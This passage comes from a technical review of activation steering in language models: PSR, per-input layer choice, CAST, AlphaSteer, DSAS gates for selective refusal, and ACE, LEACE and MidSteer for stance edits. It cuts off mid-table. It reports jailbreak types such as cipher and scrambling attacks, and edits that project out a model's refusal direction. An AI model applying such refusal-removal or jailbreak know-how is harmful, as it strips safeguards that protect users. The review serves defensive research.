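Prompting gives another reason to vary the strength. When an instruction is in the context, each later token can attend to it. Suppose an attention head gives a fraction aᵢ of token i's attention to the instruction and retrieves u from it. If the head's output without the instruction was oᵢ, its new output is

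(1 − aᵢ)oᵢ + aᵢu = oᵢ + aᵢ(u − oᵢ).

The fraction aᵢ depends on the token's query, so the same instruction can change one token a lot and another hardly at all.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this in whole models. They generated an answer with an instruction in the prompt, ran the model on that answer with and without the instruction, and took the difference in activations at each token. For prompts that asked for sycophancy, the difference was close to zero at some tokens and tended to be large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic.

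They give two assumptions under which prompting would amount to adding a constant vector at one layer:

1. The changes at all tokens lie along one direction, z.
2. The changes all have the same size. (They also need the same sign.)

The measurements contradict the second assumption. Heyman and Vandeputte replace it with a weaker one, that the size can be computed from the token's activation before the edit. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models use

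h + α·relu(w·h + b)z.

If w·h + b is −3, 0.5 or 2 at three tokens, the edit adds 0, 0.5 or 2 times αz. The relu lets the edit add nothing at many tokens, whereas CLAS adds at least a little at almost every token. PSR also trains the direction z together with the readout. One version of the training makes the activations match those of the prompted model, and another only makes the prompted model's answers more likely. Both versions can discard examples where prompting failed.

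*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives a related reason why the required strength varies when an edit to one prompt token replaces an edit to several. If two tokens receive 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention, editing only the first takes four times the strength of editing both. The attention weights change as the model writes, so the required strength changes too.

The best feature of Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments is that they include trained constant vectors. The persona column averages results for three traits, including sycophancy, over three models, with steering strengths chosen so that steered answers are as coherent as prompted ones. The format column covers 12 kinds of instruction, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a given phrase, over four models. The last column gives Gemma 2 9B's scores, from 0 to 2, on Wu and colleagues' AxBench benchmark.

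| Method | Personas (0–100) | Formats (% followed) | AxBench (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 52 | 14 | 0.90 |
| PSR, one layer | 67 | 62 | 0.90 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 90 | 55 | 1.05 |
| PSR, all layers | 91 | 68 | 1.12 |
| Prompting | 86 | 72 | 1.05 |

On personas, computing the strength helped when the edit acted at a single layer, but made almost no difference with a constant vector at every layer. The frozen model seems to add the variation that a constant vector lacks. At the edited layer, a constant vector made the activations less like the prompted model's than they were without steering. In later layers, the activations became more like the prompted model's, and the effect began to concentrate on the same tokens.

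The format results are stronger evidence for computing the strength. With a trained constant vector at one layer, the model followed the format 14% of the time, only slightly more often than without steering. With PSR at the same layers, it did so 62% of the time. But these edits acted only on the answer's tokens, and a constant vector might do better on the prompt, where LoRA had most of its effect. Constant vectors at all layers reached 55% on average and beat PSR on one of the four models, Mistral 7B.

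Matching the prompted model's activations worked best on personas, but making the answers more likely worked better on most formats. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that changes along one direction can't reproduce some instructions, so the first assumption also fails. Five of the 12 formats also require a detail, such as the number of sections, that can't be passed to a single edit.

A higher AxBench score can come with side effects. PSR's answers expressed the concept more strongly than prompted answers but were less relevant to the user's request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) separately compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that no activation edit, including PSR, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects.

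### Choosing the layer for each input

Another option is to keep the edit's strength fixed and choose its layer based on the input. A toy model shows why this could help. Suppose a later step turns a score s into 3·relu(s − 3). Adding 2 before this step raises the output by 6 when s = 4 but does nothing when s = 0. Adding 2 after the step raises the output by 2 in both cases. The edit therefore raises the output more if it is made before the step when s = 4, and after the step when s = 0.

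Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to choose the steering layer based on an embedding of the question. For each training question, they tried every layer and used the one with the highest steerability as the network's target. At run time, the code adds the difference-of-means vector for the predicted layer.

On new questions, the predictor raised average steerability over the best fixed layer from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama 2 7B and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen 1.5 14B. These gains of 19% and 12% are far below the 55% and 86% possible when choosing the layer using the correct answers. The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. When extra text in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behavior, the gains ranged from 12% to 47%.

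Gadgil and colleagues also tested longer answers about truthfulness and safety. With difference-of-means vectors, the predictor increased steerability in both models. Steerability compares the probabilities of given good and bad answers, so it doesn't directly measure how often the model would write a good one.

Choosing a layer is a special case of giving every layer its own strength, with all but one set to zero. CLAS can adjust the strengths at all layers for every token, while the predictor chooses a layer once per prompt. Nobody has compared the two directly, or compared the predictor with trained constant vectors at every layer. Until someone does, a predictor makes most sense when the vectors are already extracted and the edit has to stay at one layer.

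### Whether to preserve the activation's length

Adding a constant vector to an activation h changes both the direction and the length of h, and the same vector turns a short activation further than a long one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the vector to a chosen fraction of the activation's length, which makes the strength state-dependent without any training. For example, a fraction of 0.4 adds a vector of length 2 to an activation of length 5.

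Other methods rotate the activation without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows that, at a fixed length, adding a vector and removing a direction are both special cases of rotation. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that preserving the length is essential, because its length-preserving rotation worked far better than an earlier formula that changed the length. But that comparison only shows a problem with that formula, and other ways of changing the length may be harmless or even useful.

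Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects. For an activation of length r and a steering direction z of length one, their general edit is

βr(γz + √(1 − γ²)p),

where p is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to z. The number γ sets the angle to z, and β sets the length relative to the original. With β = 1, the edit is a pure rotation.

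If h = (3, 4) and z = (1, 0), then h has length 5 and γ is 0.6. Rotating h to γ = 0.8 gives (4, 3). Adding a multiple of z to h to reach the same angle gives about (5.33, 4), which has length 6.67. Both results point in the same direction, but rotation shrinks the part perpendicular to z from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it at 4. Since that part contains everything else the activation represents, a large rotation could plausibly damage fluency.

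Aparin and Gaintseva first tested whether the concept information is in an activation's direction or its length. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, linear classifiers worked almost as well when every activation was rescaled to length one. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. An activation's direction therefore contains nearly all of the information about these concepts.

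Length still affected the quality of the text. At γ = 0.7, increasing β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the wanted behavior changed by at most about 2.5 points across the lengths tested. At high strengths, adding along z to reach a chosen angle also did less damage than pure rotation. But when every token received the same additive strength, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

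The choice therefore hardly matters for a gentle edit, but for a strong one, a target angle with some increase in length is worth trying. The best increase is unknown because Aparin and Gaintseva tried no value above 1.2 and edited only one layer in each model.

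## Limiting refusal to chosen requests

Selective refusal needs an edit whose strength is close to zero on ordinary requests and large on the chosen ones. CAST uses a threshold to switch on a refusal vector, AlphaSteer uses a linear map whose output is close to zero on harmless prompts, and DSAS uses a classifier to set the strength at every token.

### What a constant refusal vector does to ordinary requests

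Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, tested seven chat models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused without steering, with a constant refusal vector, and with conditional activation steering (CAST).

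| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100 / 90.7 | 0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |
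| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |

On six of the seven models, the constant vector made the model refuse at least 80% of harmless prompts. Someone who tested only harmful prompts would have seen an improvement on every model and preferred the constant vector to CAST on six of them. On the largest Qwen model, the constant vector raised refusals of harmful prompts by less than 4 points and refusals of harmless ones by almost 78.

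Lee and colleagues grade refusals crudely, counting a reply as a refusal if a classifier flags it or if it contains a phrase such as "sorry", "illegal" or "harm". But this method counts at most 5.2% of any unedited model's replies to harmless prompts as refusals, so false matches can't explain much of the damage.

*AlphaSteer* reports a similar result for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. A constant refusal vector gave Llama 3.1 8B a perfect refusal score on them, but it also cut the share of XSTest questions that the model fully answered from 92% to 4%. These questions are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Some of the perfect score may come from broken text. In one example, the steered model answered an encoded harmful request with an encoded string that decodes to nonsense, although the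 reported defense success rate against that type of attack was 100%.

A better constant vector causes fewer false refusals. A method called Surgical removes the part of the refusal vector that causes them, then adds the rest for every prompt. In the same tests on Llama, it refused 83% of jailbreaks and answered 62% of XSTest, which is much better than 4% but still far below the unedited model. But all these vectors are extracted, and neither group trained one on both kinds of prompt, so the results don't show the best that a constant offset can do.

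### CAST: a threshold on one direction

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one vector to detect requests and another to produce refusals.

Lee and colleagues compute the refusal vector v from 100 Alpaca instructions, each combined with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. At each layer, they average the activations over the opening words, subtract the overall mean and take the first principal component, the direction along which these averages vary most.

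They extract the condition vector c in the same way, but from whole prompts. The harmful examples are 4,050 prompts that a language model wrote in 45 categories of harm, each paired with a random Alpaca instruction as the harmless example.

To check a new prompt, CAST projects its activation h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and the projection. This works out to

score = |c·h| / (|c||h|).

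With c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, so the score does not depend on the sign of h's component along c. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through tanh, which compresses large entries.) Harmful prompts may score higher than harmless ones at one layer and lower at another, so the rule can be to steer either when the score is above the threshold or when it is below.

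A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold opens the gate. It picks the combination with the highest F1, a measure that balances catching harmful prompts against triggering on harmless ones. The chosen settings differ widely between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, while in Zephyr it opens when the score at layer 2 is above 0.558. In the released code, the setting "smaller" means that the threshold is smaller than the score, so the gate opens on high scores.

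CAST makes this check once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, the code adds the refusal vectors at a range of layers for every token of the answer. In the results above, CAST refused 70 to 91% of harmful prompts and 2 to 7% of harmless ones without changing the model's weights.

### Combining conditions

Several conditions can share one refusal vector, each with its own layer and threshold. For example, the model can refuse a prompt that contains either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the threshold comparison makes the model refuse when a condition is not met, as in "refuse everything except health questions".

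Lee and colleagues tested these rules by having GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca instructions into each of five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They used 700 prompts per category to build the condition vectors and 500 to test them. With the reversed rules, the model also refused requests on topics absent from training, including gambling and financial advice. For most categories, the reversed rules worked better than telling the model in the prompt what to refuse.

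Reversed rules worked better when the allowed category was more different from the others. Under a rule that allowed only hate speech, the model refused other prompts more reliably than under one that allowed only legal opinions, because hate speech was further in meaning from the other categories.

The bank could therefore write its rule as "refuse investment advice" or as "refuse everything except ordinary banking." The first rule lets through any request for investment advice that the gate fails to detect. The second stops unexpected requests, but it also blocks ordinary banking questions that the gate fails to detect. "What is a share?" is a hard case for both rules, and most of the harmless test prompts in these experiments were much easier. Joining conditions with "or" also adds up their mistakes, so five conditions that each trigger wrongly on 2% of ordinary messages can together affect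 up to 10%.

A gate can also fail on prompts that have nothing to do with the target. *AlphaSteer* tested CAST on three newer models and found that accuracy fell to 0% on both sets of mathematics problems. In Llama, most of these problems scored on the harmful side of the threshold. The gate had learned to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, and mathematics problems differ from Alpaca instructions in ways unrelated to harm. Adding mathematics to the harmless examples might fix this case, but another unusual kind of prompt could cause the same failure.

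### AlphaSteer: no edit on the span of harmless activations

AlphaSteer replaces h with h + λΔh, where λ is the steering strength and Δ is the matrix meant to make Δh zero on harmless prompts and equal to a refusal vector r on harmful ones. AlphaSteer fits Δ in two steps.

The first step protects harmless prompts. Put their activations, recorded at the last token, in the columns of a matrix H_b. The requirement is

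ΔH_b = 0,

so every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors x that satisfy this make up the null space. To find them, note that

xᵀH_bH_bᵀx = |H_bᵀx|²,

which is zero exactly when x is perpendicular to all the columns. The null space is therefore spanned by the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero. This matrix is only d × d, however many prompts there are. With those eigenvectors in the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto the null space, and PH_b = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = BP then leaves all the recorded harmless activations unchanged.

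The second step chooses B so that harmful activations produce r. With the harmful activations in the columns of H_m, and a matrix R whose columns are all copies of r, it minimizes

|BPH_m − R|² + α|BP|².

The second term keeps the map small to limit overfitting. Setting the gradient to zero gives

B = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one.

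Because the columns of R are identical, this formula simplifies considerably. Every row of Δ solves the same regression problem, scaled by one entry of r, so Δ = rwᵀ for a single vector w, and the edit is

h + λ(w·h)r.

AlphaSteer therefore also adds a fixed direction with a computed strength. The readout w is fitted to give 1 on harmful prompts, under the constraint that it gives 0 on harmless ones. Each layer then needs two vectors instead of a full matrix and, at width 4,096, about 8,000 multiplications per token instead of 16.8 million.

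For example, suppose the harmless activations are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the harmful ones are (3, 2) and (1, 2). The null space of the harmless activations is the second coordinate axis. If we ignore the penalty term, w is (0, 0.5), so harmless prompts get a strength of 0 and harmful ones a strength of 1. A new harmless prompt with activation (1, 0.2) gets a strength of 0.1, because its activation lies slightly outside the span of the recorded harmless activations.

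With thousands of real prompts, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so *AlphaSteer* treats the smallest 60% as zero. At width 4,096, this protects 1,638 directions and leaves about 2,458 for detecting harm.

### How well AlphaSteer works

The fit used about 14,000 harmless prompts, mostly from Alpaca, and 2,000 malicious ones. The refusal vector was the difference in means between the malicious prompts the model refused and those it answered, 720 in total. The test applied seven types of jailbreak, none of which appeared in training, to 100 harmful questions. Each cell gives the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

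| Method | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest fully answered | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48 / 21 / 25 | 92 / 97 / 82 | 81 / 96 / 79 |
| Constant vector | 100 / 100 / 99 | 4 / 72 / 6 | 65 / 1 / 0 |
| Surgical | 83 / 80 / 42 | 62 / 72 / 88 | 80 / 66 / 68 |
| CAST | 81 / 67 / 73 | 90 / 94 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98 | 91 / 96 / 79 | 84 / 95 / 79 |

With AlphaSteer, the model refused nearly as many jailbreaks as it did with the constant vector, and its XSTest score stayed within 3 points of the unedited model's. AlphaSteer's harmless training prompts included some mathematics, which could have given it an unfair advantage over CAST on GSM8K. But removing the mathematics prompts lowered its GSM8K accuracy by at most 4 points, so AlphaSteer also protected accuracy on a topic missing from its training prompts.

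The refusal rates depend on the grader. On an attack that hides requests in a cipher, the unedited Llama model's refusal rate was 0% when graded by GPT-4o and 100% when graded by Llama Guard 3, which often labeled compliant answers as safe. The table uses GPT-4o's grades.

Protection also requires many harmless examples. With 3,000 instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91% to 58%. With 1,000, general performance fell further, while the share of jailbreaks refused rose to 99.7%. The worst version would again have scored best on a test of harmful prompts alone. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models with image inputs lost some general ability when the null space was computed from too few harmless activations.

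The share of eigenvalues treated as zero determines the trade-off. The overall score below averages Llama's results on XSTest, GSM8K, another mathematics test and a test of general instructions.

| Share treated as zero | Jailbreaks refused | Overall score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8 | 67.4 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 42.1 |

The strength λ also needs care, because a slightly weaker setting can make the method look useless against an attack. Against one attack that scrambles the characters of a request, Llama refused none of the requests at λ = 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5.

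### DSAS: a strength for every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision to steer from the edit itself. Their method, DSAS, can scale any existing edit T:

new activation = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h), with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + w₀)).

The number g(h) is the output of a linear classifier, or probe, trained to distinguish unwanted text from ordinary text. If T adds λv, the result is h + g(h)λv. When the probe's score, w·h + w₀, is −3, 0 or 3, the edit adds about 5%, 50% or 95% of λv. Each steered layer has its own probe and recomputes g at every token, so the strength can rise partway through an answer. CAST can't do this because it checks only the prompt.

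Training uses three sets of 32 sentences. The source set shows the unwanted behavior, the target set shows what should replace it, and the control set contains text that should stay the same. For each sentence, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average the activations over its tokens. They reduce the averages to five principal components and fit the probe to separate source from control. The target set affects only the edit T.

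The DSAS experiments measured toxicity rather than refusal. The table gives the percentage of toxic completions for each method at its least toxic setting, among settings that kept perplexity on Wikipedia within 5% of the original model's and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
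| Constant vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Constant vector scaled by DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Scaling the vector with DSAS reduced toxicity further at almost the same cost in MMLU accuracy, about 1 point in each case. CAST stayed within 2 points of the unedited models on MMLU here, so its collapse on mathematics in the other study isn't inevitable. (DSAS did much less well as a baseline for CLAS, where it barely improved on a fixed strength.)

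The closest thing to a refusal test is a small demonstration in which the source sentences mention bananas and the target sentences are refusals. In the published examples, the steered model continued an unrelated story almost normally. On the banana prompt, it stopped writing about bananas but didn't refuse, and wrote about cheese, fruit or a text file instead. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give no refusal rates, so we don't know how well DSAS would work for the bank. A steering strength that changes at every token might interrupt a refusal if the probe's output falls once the model has written a polite opening.

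The probes correctly classified 76 to 80% of 600 new comments. Their confidence was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the comments they rated 70% likely to be toxic were toxic. When the training data are too noisy to learn from, g stays near 0.5 and DSAS adds about half of the vector everywhere. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a safe fallback because it is no worse than ordinary steering. For selective refusal, however, it would be a serious failure, since every harmless request would receive about half of the refusal vector. A variant avoids this by multiplying g by relu(2A − 1), where A is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which turns the edit off when the probe does no better than chance.

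They also trained the probes and the edit together. Without a penalty for changing the control sentences, the strengths went to nearly 1 on all inputs, so the gate no longer distinguished between them. This supports adding keep-set examples when training any computed strength.

### Does AlphaSteer have too many parameters?

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues criticize AlphaSteer for having on the order of d² parameters, which they say makes it likely to overfit when data are scarce. They give this as the reason for its poor result on Qwen2.5-7B, the widest of their three models.

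The count overstates how much is fitted, because the matrix has rank one. It is determined by w and r, which together have about 2d numbers per layer, and r is just a difference of means. Small datasets are still a problem. At width 4,096, activations from 32 harmless sentences span at most 32 directions, so they provide no evidence about what to protect in at least 4,064 others. *AlphaSteer*'s results show that even 3,000 prompts are too few. After the reduction to five components, DSAS fits only six numbers per layer, so it can work with far less data.

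AlphaSteer has the better evidence for selective refusal when thousands of varied harmless prompts are available. A small probe is the safer choice when there are only a few dozen examples, though nobody has shown that it can produce selective refusals.

### When harmful and harmless activations overlap

All three methods depend on harmful and harmless prompts having different activations at the layer where the gate reads them, and they fail in different ways when the activations don't differ.

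With CAST, any threshold placed where harmful and harmless prompts overlap misses some harmful prompts and triggers on some harmless ones. Moving it within the overlap reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built CAST gates for toxicity and obtained an F1 of only 70 to 73%. On Gemma the gate rarely opened, so increasing the strength of the vector hardly helped. DSAS gives prompts in the overlap strengths near 0.5 whether they are harmful or not.

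AlphaSteer can't change a harmful activation that is a weighted sum of protected harmless ones. In the two-dimensional example, a harmful prompt at (3, 0) gets a strength of 0. If harmful prompts lie slightly outside the span of the protected harmless ones, for instance at (3, 0.1), w has to be (0, 10) to give them the full vector. A new harmless prompt at (1, 0.05) would then get half of that vector. The penalty on the size of the map limits this amplification but also weakens the refusals.

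One remedy is to read the activation at another layer. *AlphaSteer* chooses layers where the added vectors are much longer for malicious prompts than for harmless ones, and this separation was clearer in deeper layers. A nonlinear gate might also help if the two groups are separable, but not linearly. However, replacing AlphaSteer's linear fit with a small neural network lowered the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered from 91% to 64%, while the share of jailbreaks refused rose by less than 2 points. The researchers suspect overfitting. If no layer separates the two groups, the gate needs another source of information, such as a separate text classifier like the one Mitchell and colleagues used for factual edits.

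### Separating gate errors from edit errors

The published rates for CAST allow a rough estimate of how often the gate wrongly stayed closed and how often the refusal vector failed.

Suppose the unedited model refuses a fraction b of the harmful prompts, the constant vector raises this to s, and the gated vector gives c. If the gate opens on a fraction q of the prompts, and those prompts are typical of the whole set, then

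c = qs + (1 − q)b, so q = (c − b)/(s − b).

For Hermes 2 Pro, q = (83.3 − 19.3)/(98.0 − 19.3), or about 0.81, so the gate missed roughly 19% of the harmful prompts. The same formula applied to harmless prompts estimates how often the gate opened by mistake. The last column is measured directly, as the share of harmful prompts that the model still answered when the vector was always on.

| Model | Harmful prompts missed by the gate | Harmless prompts that opened it | Harmful prompts answered despite the vector |
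|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Danube 3 4B | 24% | 3% | 23% |
| OLMo 7B | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 22% | 1% | 1% |

For most of these models, improving the gate would help more than improving the refusal vector, but Danube needs both. The estimates of missed prompts are probably somewhat high, because a gate is likely to miss subtler requests, which the unedited model also refuses less often. The formula doesn't work for Qwen 1.5 32B, where CAST refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than the constant vector did.

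*Residual Paving* (Hinkley and Najafirad, 2026) tested selective refusal edits on six models. Using true labels in place of the gate's decisions preserved other behavior better on every model, by a median of 12.9 points.

The two kinds of error also interact. A gate that wrongly opens on 5% of harmless prompts may cause few refusals if the vector is weak, but strengthening the vector turns more of those mistakes into refusals. *GAPS* (2026) tries to limit the damage from the edit itself. It can be added to an existing gate, and it changes only the activation entries whose current values look more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one.

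Errors in the edit may matter more for the bank than these tables suggest. Wang and Miehling (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that a single direction can control refusals that come from safety training, but even five directions don't reliably capture refusal in general contexts. The bank's refusal to give investment advice is a business rule, so a vector extracted from refusals of dangerous requests may work poorly even with a perfect gate.

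## Reversing or replacing a stance

Suppose a model supports some policies and opposes others. A request to "flip" its stance could mean making every answer more supportive, making the model support every policy, or reversing its position on each policy.

To compare the edits these requests call for, let m₀ be the average activation on prompts where the model opposes the policy, m₁ the average where it supports the policy, and r = m₁ − m₀. The number

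t = r·(h − m₀)/(r·r)

is 0 at the opposing average and 1 at the supporting one.

| Request | t becomes | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Push every answer toward support | t + α | h + αr |
| Give every answer the same stance | α | h + (α − t)r |
| Turn each stance into its opposite | 1 − t | h + (1 − 2t)r |

The first edit is a constant offset, the second a projection plus an offset, and the third a reflection around the midpoint of the two averages. A constant offset can't reverse the order of these scores at the edited layer, but the later layers may still reverse the final answers.

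### Projection and affine concept editing

Projecting r out of h gives h − (r·h)r/(r·r), which sets the component along r to zero, even if it is normally far from zero. Suppose the component averages 50 when the model opposes a policy and 54 when it supports the policy. Projection moves both averages to 0, a shift more than ten times as large as the difference between them.

Marshall and colleagues saw what this can do when they projected the refusal direction out of Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model. It answered a harmful request with digits and fragments of words. Their affine concept editing (ACE) uses a nonzero reference point instead:

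h − (r·h)r/(r·r) + (r·m₀)r/(r·r) + αr.

This edit, the second in the table, follows from two requirements. Along r, the edited activations should match the average without the behavior at α = 0 and the average with it at α = 1. In the example, these settings give 50 and 54. With ACE at α = 0, the recurrent model gave a coherent answer to the same request.

ACE was tested on refusal in ten models, using harmful prompts from AdvBench, harmless prompts from Alpaca, and Llama 3 70B as the judge. If the edit fully set the behavior, the refusal rate at each α would be the same for both kinds of prompt. Llama 3 8B came close at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, a little beyond the two averages. On the other models, ACE also brought the two rates closer together than adding a vector did, although no method fully controlled refusal in some of them.

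Marshall and colleagues did not test ACE on stances, which may be harder to edit because ACE uses one direction for every topic. Suppose support for a tax adds (2, 0) to the activation and support for a dam adds (0, 2), while opposition adds nothing. With equal numbers of prompts about each, the direction r is (1, 1). Setting α = 0 then changes the tax activation from (2, 0) to (1, −1), which removes only half the support for the tax and lowers support for the dam.

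### LEACE removes the covariance with a label

LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the smallest affine edit that removes a concept from the activations. Let z be 1 when the model supports the policy and 0 when it opposes it. LEACE minimizes the average of |Ah + b − h|² subject to

Cov(Ah + b, z) = 0.

When this covariance is zero, a linear predictor with squared loss can do no better than always giving the same answer.

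Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, restate the general solution. For a single label, and when the activations' covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, it simplifies to

h − (w·(h − μ))r, with w = Σ⁻¹r/(r·Σ⁻¹r),

where μ is the average of all activations. The edit subtracts a multiple of r, as projection does, but it measures the stance with a different readout.

For example, suppose the activations have two entries with mean zero, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1. Only the first entry differs between the stances, so r = (1, 0), and the formula gives w = (1, −1). Projection turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), while LEACE turns it into (1, 1). Both remove the covariance with the label, but the average squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE changes less because it uses the second entry to preserve part of the first. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two methods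 are identical when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

LEACE removes only linear information. If an activation entry is 0 when the model opposes a policy, and +1 or −1 equally often when the model supports it, the entry's covariance with the label is already zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, but a nonlinear layer can still recover the stance.

The smallest edit isn't always the best for steering behavior. When Marshall and colleagues replaced the projection in ACE with LEACE, their preliminary results were no better and often worse.

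### LEACE-Switch reverses the covariance

Gaintseva and colleagues adapt LEACE to exchange two concepts by changing the constraint to

Cov(Ah + b, z) = −Cov(h, z).

The solution, LEACE-Switch, subtracts twice as much:

h − 2(w·(h − μ))r.

If the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, this is the ordinary reflection h − 2(u·h)u, where u is r rescaled to length one. Ordinary reflection is always around zero, so it doesn't swap stances at 50 and 54.

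LEACE-Switch reflects around the overall average instead. With equal numbers of supporting and opposing prompts, that average is 52, so the edit swaps 50 and 54. If 90% of the prompts oppose the policy, the average is 50.4, and the edit turns 50 into 50.8 and 54 into 46.8. The covariance changes sign as required, but neither group ends up where the other was. Fitting the edit on equal numbers of both stances avoids this problem.

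LEACE-Switch also assumes that every input belongs to one of the two groups, and it always exchanges them in both directions.

### MidSteer replaces one concept with another

MidSteer, the main method of Gaintseva and colleagues, is meant for one-way replacement, such as turning dogs into cats while leaving cats alone. It uses separate labels for the source concept, z₁, and the target concept, z₂, and many inputs can have neither. The constraint is

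Cov(Ah + b, z₁) = Cov(h, z₂).

Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of h with the two labels. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the smallest edit that satisfies the constraint is

h + (w·(h − μ))(c₂ − c₁), with w = Σ⁻¹c₁/(c₁·Σ⁻¹c₁).

The readout w measures how much of the source concept is present, and the edit replaces that amount with the target concept. Like CLAS, the edit uses a fixed direction with a computed strength, but it is derived from averages and covariances, without gradient descent. It requires c₁ to be nonzero, so the layer must contain some linear trace of the source concept.

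Suppose the mean is zero, the covariance is the identity, and dogs and cats are equally common, with activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3). Three edits change the dog activation into the cat activation, but they have different effects on other inputs.

| Edit | Dog (3, 0) | Cat (0, 3) | Unrelated (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | (−3, 6) | (−3, 3) |
| Reflect | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
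| MidSteer | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The constant offset preserves the cat prompt's topic but pushes unrelated prompts toward cats. Reflection preserves the unrelated prompt but changes the cat prompt's topic to dogs. MidSteer preserves both here because the cat prompt's score under w is zero. The constraint doesn't guarantee a score of zero, so the target concept can change when its activations overlap with the source concept's.

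This overlap can be complete for opposite stances. If every prompt either supports or opposes a policy, then z₂ = 1 − z₁ and c₂ = −c₁, so MidSteer becomes LEACE-Switch. Adding neutral prompts may not help. If opposition, neutrality and support lie at 50, 52 and 54 along one line, any affine edit that moves support to 50 and keeps neutrality at 52 must also move opposition to 54.

Turning supportive answers into opposed ones while leaving neutral and already opposed answers unchanged requires a gate or another nonlinear edit, unless the activations represent support and opposition along different directions. If it is acceptable for neutral answers to become opposed too, ACE is enough.

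### Turning dogs into cats in Llama 2

Gaintseva and colleagues tested these edits on Llama 2 7B and two Qwen2.5 models. They estimated each concept's covariance from 1,000 prompts and the general covariance from 50,000, although about 5,000 were enough for Llama. They edited the output of every attention layer. For each concept, they used 80 prompt templates, such as "Write a short story about a dog", and generated ten answers to each.

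The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores, from 0 to 10, for how strongly the answers relate to each animal. A strength of 2 is an exact reflection for the first two methods, and a strength of 1 is the exact solution for MidSteer.

| Edit (strength) | Dog prompts: dog / cat | Cat prompts: dog / cat | Wolf prompts: wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary reflection (2) | 6.8 / 3.8 | 8.3 / 1.9 | 9.5 |
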